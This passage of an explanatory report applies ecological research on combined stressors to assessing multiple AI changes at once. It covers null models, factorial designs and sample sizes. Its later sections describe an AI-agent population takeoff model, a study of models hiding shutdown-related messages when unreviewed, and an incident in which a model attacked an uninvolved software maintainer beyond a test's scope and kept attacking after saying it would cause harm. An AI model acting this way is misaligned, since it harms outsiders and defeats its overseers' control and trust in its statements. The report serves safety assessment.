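If the null model predicts that 10 milligrams per litre of a mixture will kill half the animals, but 4 milligrams is enough, the ratio is 2.5. By convention, a ratio above 2 counts as synergy, a ratio below 0.5 counts as antagonism, and anything in between is close enough to the prediction. Cedergreen says the middle band is wide because small departures are hard to detect and to reproduce in repeat experiments. She acknowledges that the band can hide some real synergies.

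Some researchers apply the same cut-offs to effects instead of concentrations. Schäfer, Baikova and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Biodiversity Loss on Freshwater Ecosystem Functions*, divide the observed effect by the predicted one, so a ratio above 2 still indicates synergy. *Impact of perfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) and PFAS mixtures on lipid metabolism*, a study of liver cells, divides the predicted effect by the measured one, so a ratio below 0.5 indicates synergy. Anyone who reports a ratio therefore has to say whether the predicted value is the numerator or the denominator.

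Schäfer and colleagues prefer the ratio to a test of statistical significance because, with enough data, even a trivial departure becomes significant. But when the predicted effect is close to zero, dividing by it can produce a huge ratio from random noise. Ratios are also hard to interpret when the effects have opposite signs. Schäfer and colleagues left out 12 of their 100 observations because the two effects had opposite signs and were both too small to tell from noise, so those cases would have needed a different definition of synergy and antagonism. The ratio is also limited because a probability can't exceed 100%. The multiplicative prediction for the simulator is 58%, so even if operators mishandled every disturbance, the ratio would be only 100 ÷ 58, or about 1.7, which is too low for the company to find synergy by this measure.

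Cedergreen and colleagues recommend subtracting the predicted value from the observed one when the outcome is a share between zero and one. The company's 62% is 8 percentage points below the additive prediction, 4 above the multiplicative one and 22 above the dominance one. A board can also understand four extra failures per hundred disturbances more easily than a ratio of 1.07.

### Whether to assume a mechanism

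Every null model makes assumptions about how harm happens, and researchers disagree about how much to rely on them. Pirotta and colleagues place the options on a spectrum. At the empirical end, researchers measure the outcome at many combinations of the two stressors and fit a smooth surface through the results. They assume very little, so there is little risk of bias, but they need a lot of data and can't safely predict anything outside the range they measured. At the mechanistic end, researchers model the process by which the stressors cause harm. This requires less data and can predict outcomes in new situations, but the predictions will be wrong if the assumed process is wrong.

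For example, North Atlantic right whales suffer from scarce prey and from entanglement in fishing gear, which makes it harder to swim and feed. With enough observations, researchers could fit a surface that shows how much a whale eats at each level of prey and entanglement. An experiment with just four conditions would effectively fit a flat plane, which would miss that feeding levels off once prey is abundant. Researchers could instead assume a standard feeding curve and assume that entanglement slows the whale's search for prey. They could then predict feeding at prey levels nobody has observed yet, but several standard curves exist, and picking the wrong one would produce errors.

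The electricity company has the same choice. It could run the simulator at five staffing levels and five agent settings, or model how long an operator takes to check each recommendation. The simulator runs would be more trustworthy for next year's staffing plan, but only with the model could the company predict what would happen with an agent twice as fast as any it has tested.

Schäfer and Piggott (2018), in *Advancing understanding and prediction in multiple stressor research through a mechanistic basis*, proposed using knowledge of mechanisms to choose the null model. Dey and Koops replied that such a method needs much more evidence that it predicts anything. Pimentel and colleagues, including Schäfer and Piggott, continue the mechanistic approach, but two of their case studies show how much judgment it leaves to the analyst. In one, slow-flowing water and salt harm mayflies through different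 mechanisms, from which they infer opposite sensitivities and choose the additive model. In the other, an insecticide and a fungicide also harm a small crustacean through different mechanisms, but they assume unrelated sensitivities and choose the multiplicative model. Either choice may be right, but knowing that the mechanisms differ is not enough to decide between the two models.

Knowing the mechanism still helps most when two changes draw on the same limited resource, because adding their separate effects can then give a badly wrong prediction. Pirotta and colleagues also think managers should care less about whether stressors interact than about which ones they can reduce to keep the total harm acceptable. That is good advice for the company's board, but the assessor still needs a null model for combinations nobody can test, since the separate effects are then the only data available.

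### Choosing and recording a null model in advance

An analyst who has already seen the 62% can get either label by picking the formula afterwards. The company should therefore fix its null model before anyone runs the two changes together:

1. Write down the outcome, the baseline and the unit, and say which direction is harmful.
2. Choose the main null model. If both changes load the same resource and the response curve is known, add the loads. If there is evidence that the changes cause trouble in different situations, add the effects, and if there is evidence that they spoil the same cases, use the larger effect. For other yes-or-no outcomes, use a + b − ab. For expected costs, add.
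3. Record the formula as well as its name. Pirotta and colleagues use "response addition" for a + b, while Cedergreen lists the same term as a name for a + b − ab.
4. List the other null models that a reasonable critic might prefer, so that the report can give a range.
5. State the smallest departure that would change the decision, and the mechanism that might cause it.
6. Date the record. If someone later has a good reason to change the null model, report the results under both.

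For the agent and the staff cut, the company would record a + b − ab as the main null model, because nobody yet knows whether the two changes affect the same disturbances. It would list the additive and dominance models as alternatives. It would also record that it expects a result above the prediction, since fewer people will be left to catch the agent's mistakes, and that a departure of ten points would matter. Once the company has measured each change alone, it can fill in a prediction of 58% and a range from 40% to 70%. The eventual result of 62% is inside the range and only four points above the prediction, so the company has not found an interaction large enough to matter, though it has found that its operators would mishandle more than half of all disturbances.

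## What ecology found when stressors were combined

For most combinations of AI changes, nobody has a simulator result to compare with a prediction, but an assessor still needs some idea of how often such predictions fail and in which direction. Ecologists have compared predictions with results in hundreds of experiments. When they combined two stressors, amplification was less common than many of them had expected. Experiments with five or more stressors are much rarer, and their results are more worrying.

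### How often two stressors amplify each other

*Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (Crain and colleagues, 2008) covers 171 studies that manipulated at least two stressors in marine or coastal systems. In the same year, Emily Darling and Isabelle Côté analysed 112 experiments on animal deaths in the sea, in fresh water and on land. In 2016, Michelle Jackson and colleagues analysed 286 responses to pairs of stressors, taken from 88 freshwater papers.

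| Review | Null model | Synergy | Antagonism | No clear departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crain and colleagues | Additive | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| Darling and Côté | Additive on a logarithmic scale | About a third | Over 40% | Under a quarter |
| Jackson and colleagues | Additive | 28% | 41% | 16% |

Jackson and colleagues classed their remaining 15% separately as "reversed" because these pairs pushed the outcome in the opposite direction from the prediction.

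The shares differ partly because the reviews cover different outcomes. In the marine studies, interactions tended to be antagonistic in whole communities and in organisms that make their own food, such as algae. They tended to be synergistic in single populations and in organisms that eat others. A review of animal deaths would therefore probably report more synergy than a review of river communities, even if both used the same null model.

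Whether an interaction counts as a synergy or an antagonism also depends on the scale. Darling and Côté added the logarithms of relative death rates, which is equivalent to multiplying the risks. That usually predicts more deaths than adding percentage points does, so some of their antagonisms would be synergies on the other scale. The original researchers' own labels are no more reliable, because 32% of marine studies contained unnoticed switches of null model (Griffen, 2016).

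The last column is the least reliable, because it includes experiments that were too small to detect an interaction. With four tanks per treatment, only a large departure from the prediction stands out from the ordinary differences between tanks.

A newer synthesis of 51 freshwater studies looks much more reassuring. Schäfer and colleagues found that the combined effects of several stressors were largely predictable from the effects of each one. For ecosystem functions such as leaf decomposition, they found antagonism in 14% of cases. But their cut-offs were so wide that an effect 1.9 times as large as predicted counted as no interaction. That margin may be acceptable for comparing rivers, but it is too wide for the electricity company's board, which tolerates a 2% risk. By the same standard, a risk of 3.8% would count as consistent with a prediction of 2%.

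How often a type of interaction occurs is also a poor guide to its size. Antagonism was slightly more common than synergy in the marine studies, but the average interaction across all of them was synergistic. An antagonistic combination can still be far worse than either change alone, as with the company's simulator result of 62%, which is antagonistic under the additive model.

These counts are more useful for checking an assessor's own list than for estimating the chance that two AI changes will amplify each other. If a team examines twenty pairs and reports fifteen synergies and no antagonism, it has probably looked only for synergies. Assessors should not assume a one-in-three chance of amplification, because ecologists tend to study pairs that they expect to be interesting, and no one has shown that organisations respond to pairs of changes as animals do.

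### Drawing stressors at random

Most of these experiments tested only two stressors. In those that added a third, Crain and colleagues found that it changed the interaction in two thirds of cases and doubled the number of synergies.

Few researchers test more than two factors at once because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A full experiment with ten factors needs 1,024 treatments, each with several replicates. The ecologist Matthias Rillig and his team screened more than a thousand papers on soil and found that about 99% covered only one or two factors, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *How Multiple Factors of Global Change Affect Soil* (2019).

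The team's own experiment, *The role of multiple global change factors in driving soil functions* (2019), avoided this problem by testing the effect of the number of factors rather than of particular combinations. The researchers used ten factors: warming, drought, nitrogen deposition, salt, a heavy metal (copper), microplastics, an antibiotic, a fungicide, a herbicide and an insecticide. They applied each one alone to containers holding about 30 grams of soil. They applied randomly chosen sets of factors to other containers, in increasing numbers up to all ten. They then measured soil processes, physical properties such as how well the soil holds together in crumbs, and fungal diversity.

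Soil functions and fungal diversity declined as the number of factors rose, whichever factors were drawn. The number alone was usually enough to predict the direction of the change. Knowing which factors were present helped to predict its size, but precise prediction became nearly impossible with many factors.

When five, eight or ten factors were combined, the soil began to repel water. In TheScienceBreaker's *How many factors of global change affect soils*, Rillig recalls that there had been no indication of this with one or two factors. A researcher who had tested every factor alone, and even some pairs, would have had no reason to measure water repellency.

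Simple arithmetic shows why random draws can detect such effects. Suppose that the ten factors have an average effect of ā (pronounced "a-bar") when each acts alone. Every factor has the same chance of being in a draw, so if effects add up and nothing interacts, containers with k factors will change by k × ā on average. Plotted against k, the averages form a straight line. Now suppose that each pair of factors also has an extra effect, which averages b̄ across all the pairs. Then

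average effect of k factors = kā + [k(k − 1) ÷ 2] × b̄

and the line bends. With illustrative values of −1 for ā and −0.1 for b̄, it bends like this:

| Factors | Pairs among them | Separate effects | Extra effect of pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| 5 | 10 | −5 | −1.0 | −6.0 |
| 8 | 28 | −8 | −2.8 | −10.8 |
| 10 | 45 | −10 | −4.5 | −14.5 |

The interaction makes up about 5% of the total with two factors, which would be too small to distinguish from noise, but 31% with ten. Interactions too weak to detect in any one pair can therefore matter a great deal when there are many pairs. The regulator faced the same problem when it dropped 170 of its 190 pairs.

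This shortcut gives only an average, so the researchers could learn that eight factors together did more damage than their separate effects predicted, but not which of the 28 pairs caused the extra damage or whether it came from groups of three.

### Strong factors and total stress

More factors may also do more damage because a larger draw from the pool is more likely to include an especially harmful one. In a pool of twelve, a draw of two has a one-in-six chance of including any given factor, and a draw of eight has a two-in-three chance. Average damage would therefore increase with the number of factors even if only one of the twelve had any effect.

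Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Number and dissimilarity of global change factors influences soil properties and functions*, tried to separate these explanations. They tested twelve factors singly, then made 50 random draws each of two, five and eight factors, and kept the soil in small bioreactors for 42 days. They used the single-factor results to calculate the predictions of the additive, multiplicative and dominance models for each draw, then tested whether the number of factors improved the prediction.

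Knowing the number of factors hardly improved the prediction for soil acidity. The null models already explained 85% of the variation, so a few strong factors accounted for most of the change. For decomposition, knowing the number did improve the prediction. None of the twelve factors had a significant effect on decomposition alone, but combinations of eight drawn from them slowed it. Regulators of chemical mixtures similarly worry that ingredients could be harmful together even when each is below its own safe limit.

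Bi and colleagues mainly asked whether it matters how different the factors are. They described each factor by its separate effects on seven soil properties, then added up the distances between every two factors in a draw. Draws of more dissimilar factors departed further from the null models, and synergies became more frequent for decomposition and for two of the four enzymes measured. (Enzyme activity mostly rose, so synergy there means a bigger change, not necessarily a more harmful one.) But they saw no obvious change in how often interactions occurred as the number of factors rose from two to eight.

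They suggest several reasons. Different kinds of factor can act on each other directly, as when drought concentrates a chemical in the remaining water. A microbe that adapts to one factor may be partly protected against a similar one, but adapting to two very different factors can involve a trade-off. And if the species that tolerate salt differ from those that tolerate a pesticide, few will survive both.

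Assessors can therefore reasonably use dissimilarity to help choose which combinations to study, but similarity is a poor reason to dismiss a combination. The electricity company's agent and data centre are similar in that both add to operators' workload, but together they could push operators onto the steep part of the curve, where operators start missing alarms.

Which factors are present still matters when there are many. Rodríguez del Río, Scheu and Rillig (2025), in *Soil microbial responses to multiple global change factors as assessed by metagenomics*, sequenced the DNA in 70 samples from the 2019 experiment. Soils with eight factors had microbial communities unlike those under any single factor, with more mycobacteria, a group that includes some human pathogens. But the ten samples with eight factors fell into two clusters, seven with salt and three without, a difference that counting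 factors would miss.

The 2019 experiment also can't show whether eight mild stressors are worse than one severe stressor, because a container with eight factors gets more stress in total than a container with one. Schäfer and colleagues make this criticism of most research on the subject. In their own analysis, they used species loss to measure the intensity of stress, and compared cases with the same loss but different numbers of stressors. Ecosystem functions declined more steeply with species loss when more stressors were present. That supports the idea that the number of stressors matters in its own right, although species loss is an indirect measure of intensity and 85% of the data came from small experiments that lasted less than 90 days.

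### Removing one stressor at a time

Someone facing ten stressors will want to know which one to remove. Rillig concluded from the 2019 results that "everything helps!", but a later experiment from the same university suggests that this is too optimistic.

Rongstock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Global change factors differ in effect when acting alone*, tested six factors common in cities: warming, drought, salt, nitrogen deposition, particles from car tyres, and surfactants, which are chemicals found in detergents. They applied each factor alone to untreated soil, then all six together, then all six with one left out at a time. If a factor had the same effect in combination as it had alone, leaving it out would reverse the effect of adding it.

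Salt was mostly harmful alone, and leaving it out of the full mixture improved almost everything. Warming alone had neutral or positive effects, and it increased the activity of one enzyme. Yet leaving it out of the mixture raised the activity of all three enzymes. Warming therefore reduced enzyme activity when the other five factors were present, even though it looked harmless or even helpful when tested alone. Leaving out nitrogen, tyre particles or surfactants, three of the six factors, made no measurable difference.

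The design needs only fourteen treatments for six factors: one with none, six with a single factor, one with all six, and six with all but one. A full experiment would need 64. Its results are also more practical than those from random draws, since a manager has to choose which particular project to cancel. However, it tests each factor only alone or with all the others present. If two factors can each do the same damage, removing just one will appear useless, although removing both would help.

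This is a reason for the electricity company to be cautious about its AI agent, even if separate tests show that it reduces mistakes. The board might respond to those tests by looking elsewhere for ways to reduce risk. But once the experienced operators have left and the data centre has opened, removing the agent could still reduce risk the most.

### Whether diversity still protects the soil

Diversity gives an ecosystem something like insurance, because if one species fails, another may fill its role. Most of the evidence for this comes from ecosystems under little stress or only a few kinds of stress, so researchers have begun to test whether this protection holds when many stressors act at once.

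In *Multiple anthropogenic pressures eliminate the effects of soil microbial diversity* (2022), Yang, Ryo and colleagues prepared 370 small soil systems. Half had a diverse mix of microbes, and half had a mix diluted until 64% of the types of bacteria and 53% of the types of fungi were gone. The researchers then applied up to ten factors, drawn at random. The diverse soils respired more and had more active enzymes with no more than about four factors, but this advantage disappeared when many factors were applied.

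The diverse soils lost their advantage as fungi became less abundant and one cluster of closely associated fungi and bacteria, many of which break down dead matter, became less common. Extinction doesn't explain the loss, since the number of microbial types showed no consistent decline. But even a species that survives can do little to take over another's work if it has become very scarce.

*Concurrent anthropogenic stressors affect plant–soil systems with different plant diversity levels* reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers grew either three or nine grassland species in each of 236 pots and exposed them to up to eight stressors over four months. They used each draw of stressors once with three species and once with nine, so they could compare the two diversity levels under the same stressors. Adding stressors changed the soil in the same direction at both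 levels and tended to reduce the effect of plant diversity. However, there were only eight stressors to draw from, so every pot with eight had the same combination, and the results for those pots may reflect those particular stressors as much as their number.

Garzón‐Ladino, Zhou and colleagues (*Soil Biodiversity Supports Agroecosystem Services Under Multiple Global Change Factors*, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that the positive effect of soil diversity persisted as the number of global change factors increased. They grew wheat outdoors near Seville in 400 pots, with four levels of soil diversity and up to eight factors.

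The setting may explain some of the disagreement. These pots held about twelve kilograms of soil with growing plants and were exposed to the weather. The drought treatment was a two-week break in watering. How success was measured probably matters too. Garzón‐Ladino and colleagues averaged many indicators into one score, and an average can stay high while one function fails. Intermediate numbers of factors increased wheat growth but often reduced decomposition or the fungi that help roots take up nutrients. They also list the diversity of four groups of soil organisms among their 19 indicators. If the score includes those, diverse soils will do better partly by definition.

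Yang and colleagues' separate measurements are the better guide for an organisation that needs every function to work. A power company can't make up for a failed alarm system with excellent dispatch. Its insurance might be a second supplier, or operators trained in different plants, and the company has probably only seen how well that insurance works when one thing goes wrong. The soil results don't show that such insurance will fail under several changes at once, but they are a good reason not to assume it will work.

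### What carries over to AI

Soil is convenient to study because samples are much alike. Bi and colleagues had 20 untreated containers and eight for each factor applied alone. The electricity company can repeat a simulator session or a test of its agent, but it can't rerun the year without the staff cut, and it has no unchanged copy of itself to compare against.

People, unlike soil microbes, can also prepare for changes that haven't happened yet. This can make combined changes either more or less dangerous than an experiment with fixed doses would suggest. If managers hear that the operators are retiring, they can train replacements or delay introducing the agent, but attackers who hear the news can wait until the operators have left. Microbes do adapt to stress they have already experienced, and Yang and colleagues think that their farm soil was already used to it.

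Attackers are a particular problem for random draws, which estimate how bad a typical combination is, because an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose that 19 out of 20 combinations of weaknesses are harmless and the last lets an intruder black out a city. The average would look reassuring, but the attacker would use the harmful combination. Even when there is no attacker, organisations don't pick their changes at random. The company is cutting staff partly because it bought an agent, so those two changes are causally linked, unlike drought and copper.

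The count means less outside the laboratory, so a company shouldn't use the number of changes as a risk score. Bi and colleagues could define one dose of copper as 100 milligrams per kilogram of soil, but nobody has defined an equivalent unit for AI deployment. The company's assessor listed the agent and the alarm monitor as one change, but another assessor might have listed them as two, and the real risk would have been the same. Ecologists also chose mostly pollutants and other known pressures to combine, whereas a list of AI changes may include better tools for finding faults, so a longer list isn't necessarily worse.

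The experiments are more useful for showing how predictions go wrong. Changes that each look harmless when tested separately can do damage together, as happened with decomposition. As changes accumulate, predictions of the size of their combined effect become less reliable, even when its direction is clear. The worst effect may also be on something that nobody had reason to measure after testing each change alone. The company can widen its range of predictions for the period after September, when all four changes are in place, and track a few outcomes that raised no concern in its separate assessments, such as how long crews take to restore power after a minor fault. The experiments offer less help with the order or pace of changes, because the researchers usually applied all the factors at once.

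### Models of AI populations

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems rather than from ecological experiments. These models describe how population sizes change over time as organisms multiply, compete and die. In a population model the dose can grow by itself, whereas in a stressor experiment the researcher sets the dose and measures the response.

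*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) shows what difference this makes. It treats AI agents as a population that gains members when agents successfully acquire resources and loses members to the defences around them. In simplified form,

change in population per week = N × [s(N) − d]

where N is the number of agents, s(N) is the number of new agents that each one adds per week on average, and d is the share that defenders shut down. If agents work alone, s doesn't depend on N. A population of agents that are individually too weak will then shrink, however large it is at the start.

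If agents collaborate, the number of new agents each one adds per week (s) rises with the population size (N). Suppose, for illustration, that defenders shut down 10% of agents a week, and that each agent adds 0.05 new ones a week in a population of 100 but 0.10 in a population of 1,000. A population that starts at 900 will die out and one that starts at 1,100 will grow, although no individual agent in the larger population is more capable. Someone who tested one agent and multiplied the result by 1,100 would predict a decline. This is the same kind of error as adding up the effects of separate stressors, except that here the changes being combined are all copies of one thing.

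The threshold follows from the model's assumptions, so the model shows that such a takeoff is possible, not that existing agents are near it. To apply the model, an assessor would have to measure how much collaboration improves the agents' success and how quickly defenders remove them. *Ecology of AI Agents* proposes deploying gradually larger populations while testing how their capability scales, then using the results to estimate the critical size. But the estimate has to come from populations below the threshold. If collaboration helps little among 500 agents and a great deal among 1,000, tests on the smaller group will overestimate the threshold.

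## Testing several AI changes together

Ecologists learned how stressors combine by applying them together in the same tank or pot. The electricity company can do much the same in a control-room simulator, and an AI developer can test a model this way in a sandbox. But every joint test takes time, so an assessor has to decide which combinations to run and how often to repeat each one, because they can miss a serious interaction if they run too few repeats.

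### Why changing one thing at a time is not enough

The company's illustrative blackout risks fit into a two-by-two table:

| | All experienced operators | A third fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI agent | 1% | 2% |
| With the AI agent | 2% | 6% |

An assessor who tests each change alone sees 1%, 2% and 2%. Those three numbers would be the same if the last cell held 3% or 30%. The interaction is a comparison of all four cells:

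interaction = (6% − 2%) − (2% − 1%) = 3 percentage points

The first bracket is what the agent adds after the staff cut, and the second is what it adds before.

Introducing the changes one after the other doesn't show whether they interact. If the agent comes first, the company never sees the effect of the staff cut alone, so it can't tell whether the last four points come from an interaction or whether the staff cut would have added them without the agent.

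This subtraction uses the additive null model. An assessor who prefers another null model needs the same four cells and a different formula.

### Full, fractional and covering designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors, the things the tester varies. Each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so testers have looked for ways to test fewer.

| Design | Runs for 4 factors | Runs for 10 factors | What it can show |
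|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 5 | 11 | Separate effects only |
| Full factorial | 16 | 1,024 | Every interaction |
| Half-fraction | 8 | 512 | With 4 factors, separate effects and blends of pairs |
| Pairwise covering array | 5 | 6 | Whether some pair of settings triggers a failure |

For the company's four changes, a half-fraction could consist of the eight runs with an even number of changes: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. In these runs, whenever the agent and the staff cut match (both present or both absent), the data centre and the intrusion attempts match too. Testers therefore can't tell which of the two pairs is responsible for an interaction, a problem statisticians call confounding. The design also confounds each change's separate effect with the interaction of the other three, which testers usually assume to be small.

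Two of the three blends are easier to interpret because the company has already dropped one pair in each as harmless. If the data centre and the intruders don't interact, the first blend measures only the interaction between the agent and the staff cut. Likewise, if the staff cut and the data centre don't interact, the second measures only the interaction between the agent and the intruders. The third blend is a problem because it combines two pairs that the company kept: the agent with the data centre, and the staff cut with the intruders. If one of these interactions adds five points and the other removes five, they cancel out and the half-fraction shows neither.

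With more factors, a smaller fraction of the possible runs can be enough. For ten factors, a well-chosen 128 of the 1,024 runs can separate the interactions of all 45 pairs, as long as interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

Covering arrays save far more, by asking for less. A pairwise covering array includes every combination of settings for every pair at least once. Six runs are enough for ten yes-or-no factors:

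1. In the first run, switch everything off.
2. In the other five runs, switch each factor on three times, and give every factor a different set of three runs. There are exactly ten ways to choose three runs out of five.

Any two sets of three runs out of five must overlap, so every pair of factors is on together in at least one run. Because the sets differ, each factor in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off. Both are off in the first run.

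If one of the six runs fails, the tester can't tell which of its 45 pairs of settings caused the failure, or whether the cause was a single setting or a larger group. Covering arrays are good for finding failures but poor for estimating how much a pair raises a risk, because they leave out most combinations of the other factors.

### How many factors software failures involve

Pairwise testing is only useful if most failures need no more than two factors. To check this, a 2004 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo used reports of real software failures to count the conditions that had to hold at once. One medical ventilator, for example, could fail only when its altitude setting was zero and its air flow was below a certain rate.

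| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | NASA database | Web server | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 68% | 42% | 29% |
| 2 | 97% | 93% | 70% | 76% |
| 3 | 99% | 98% | 89% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure in these collections needed more than six conditions. But nearly a third of the web server's failures needed more than two, so a pairwise array could have missed them. Covering every group of three takes twelve runs for ten yes-or-no factors, which seems manageable.

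These figures are encouraging for AI systems but not conclusive. The ventilator fails every time its two conditions hold, so one run is enough to find the fault, but an AI agent can respond differently to the same situation. If a combination causes a failure 12% of the time, a single run will miss it 88% of the time, and the tester needs 24 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Staff cuts and new customers are also much vaguer conditions than a ventilator's altitude setting.

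### How much data an interaction needs

To estimate the size of an interaction, a tester needs far more data than to estimate a separate effect. Suppose a two-by-two test has N observations, split equally among the four cells, and individual results vary with standard deviation σ. The average effect of one change compares half the observations with the other half. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on only half the data. Their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty from chance, are

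- separate effect: 2σ ÷ √N
- interaction: 4σ ÷ √N

The estimate of the interaction is twice as uncertain as the estimate of a separate effect. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the tester needs four times the data to detect an interaction as large as the separate effect, and sixteen times the data to detect an interaction half as large. If 200 simulated disturbances are enough to detect the agent's own effect, the company needs 800 to detect an equally large interaction and 3,200 to detect an interaction half that size.

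Ecologists rarely collect nearly this much data. Burgess, Jackson and Murrell (2022), in *Are experiment sample sizes adequate to detect biologically important interactions*, examined what typical stressor experiments could have detected. Two recent reviews contained no experiment with more than six replicates per treatment, and in a third, fewer than 1% had more than eight. With four replicates, an experiment can detect a departure from the additive model only if it is very large, about two standard deviations or more. By the same formula, the threshold with twenty replicates is just under 0.9 standard deviations. In an earlier simulation, experiments with four replicates missed most of the real interactions even though 99% of measurements were within 10% of the true value.

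Burgess and colleagues suspect that most experiments need at least twenty replicates per treatment, but they offer no general rule because the number depends on the smallest interaction that would matter. If a sample is so small that only a very large result can reach statistical significance, the significant interactions will mostly be flukes or overestimates.

A tester can't safely skip changes that do little alone, because they may have large effects together. In data on bees exposed to farm chemicals, parasites and poor nutrition, Burgess and colleagues found some large interactions between factors whose separate effects were negligible.

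AI testers can repeat an experiment more cheaply than ecologists can. They can run a model thousands of times, but they learn little about other scenarios by repeating one artificial scenario.

### Single agents and groups of agents

The electricity company has one agent now, but it might later give its maintenance and trading departments their own agents. The number of agents would then be another change to test.

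*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group. In "independent" groups, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In "centralised" groups, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In "decentralised" groups, the agents debated with each other, and "hybrid" groups combined a lead agent with some direct discussion. The researchers tested 260 combinations of nine models, five arrangements and six sets of tasks, which was almost every combination possible. They gave single agents extra reasoning rounds so that groups wouldn't win just by using more computation.

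The effect of working in a group depended heavily on the task. For financial analysis, the average success rate rose from 35% for single agents to 63% for centralised groups. For planning in the game Minecraft, it fell from 57% for single agents to 17% for independent groups, and every other kind of group also did worse than a single agent. The financial tasks could be split into parts that agents researched at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps, while a group spent much of its effort discussing who should look up the recipe. A company that tested groups only on financial reports would draw the wrong conclusion about dispatch, where each decision depends on the one before.

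The paper reports that independent groups "amplified" errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra computational work caused by coordination failures. Measured by the share of tasks that failed, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 figure therefore doesn't mean that independent groups make seventeen times as many mistakes, but the comparison still favours having someone check the agents' work.

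Kim and colleagues used features of the task and the group to predict which arrangement would do best, and they were right in 87% of the cases they had held back. But their formula explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so an assessor could use such a formula to choose between designs but not to estimate a risk. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) adds that researchers have so far derived these scaling principles without a user in the loop. Control-room operators would be such users, and they may notice an error that the agents pass along, or be too busy reading five agents' messages to notice it.

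Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, look at harm more directly. They work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and write for companies that control all the agents they use. They warn that agents can be safe individually and unsafe as a group, and describe six ways this can happen:

- One agent's unreliable work spreads to others that depend on it.
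- Agents misunderstand one another, lose information or get stuck in loops.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents agree with one another's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent wrongly assumes what another knows or intends.
- Each agent pursues its own target sensibly, and the overall result is poor.

Nearly all of these require a second agent, so testing one agent alone will not reveal them. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually expose the organisation to more potential harm. Testers start with simulations. They also analyse data from real operation, compare the system with a suitable baseline, and have people try to make it fail. Reid and colleagues want several kinds of evidence to agree because no single method is reliable enough by itself.

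Testing a whole group of AI agents together takes a lot of work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the number of possible states multiplies with each added agent, that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and that agents adapt to one another while they run. So a company that adds a fourth agent can't assume that its test results for the first three still hold.

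### Twelve factors at once

The largest experiment of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied what leads models to do things people wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down. They varied twelve factors, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's wishes, and whether a human would review its actions. They set each factor randomly and independently for each of 628,653 samples, which covered 23 models in 11 artificial workplaces.

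Goals, goal conflicts and instructions had the largest effects. But the main analysis adds up the twelve effects on the log-odds scale, which assumes that no factor changes the effect of another. The researchers briefly tested a few exceptions. They checked whether an action's chance of success influenced models' behavior more when the models had a goal, when nobody was reviewing them, or when they had particular instructions about how to reason. They found no significant interactions and tested no others.

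Järviniemi and colleagues give three reasons for stopping: estimates of interactions are more uncertain, many interactions would average out across models and workplaces, and interactions are probably smaller than separate effects. The first reason is correct, as the arithmetic of sample size shows. The study's design added to the uncertainty, because actions had no chance of success in only 15% of samples, a human would review them in only 25%, and both conditions held in fewer than 4%. The second reason applies only to averages. If an interaction raises risk in one model and lowers it in another, an assessor about to deploy the first model needs to know. The third reason is plausible, but the bee data show that it isn't always true.

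Another of the researchers' checks suggests that there may be more interactions to find. For a few models and workplaces, they ran the same settings thirty times to estimate how well any formula could predict the model's behaviour from those settings. On average, their formula captured only about half of what was predictable, even with extra factors specific to each workplace. Interactions could account for some of the rest, although these estimates were rough and one came out above 100%. The institute has published its data and code, so other researchers could look for interactions without running new tests.

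### AISI's replays of its own incident

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

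UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. The combination mattered because the model could not have reached anyone outside without internet access, and the filters might have blocked the attack.

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which replayed the incident in a simulator with no internet access to test whether the model would have stopped with better evidence that its target was a real outsider. They added clarifications to the model's summary of its own work, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the test, and then let the model continue. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all sixteen, for a total of 225 per model.

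The researchers tested the clarifications in random combinations and reported the results by how many were included. As with the soil ecologists' random draws, a reader can't tell which ones mattered or whether any two reinforced each other. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all sixteen clarifications, so there was little effect to attribute to any of them.

Yet the clarifications did change Mythos 5's answers, though not its actions. After only about four of them, when the researchers stopped the task and asked, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would do real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the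 researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

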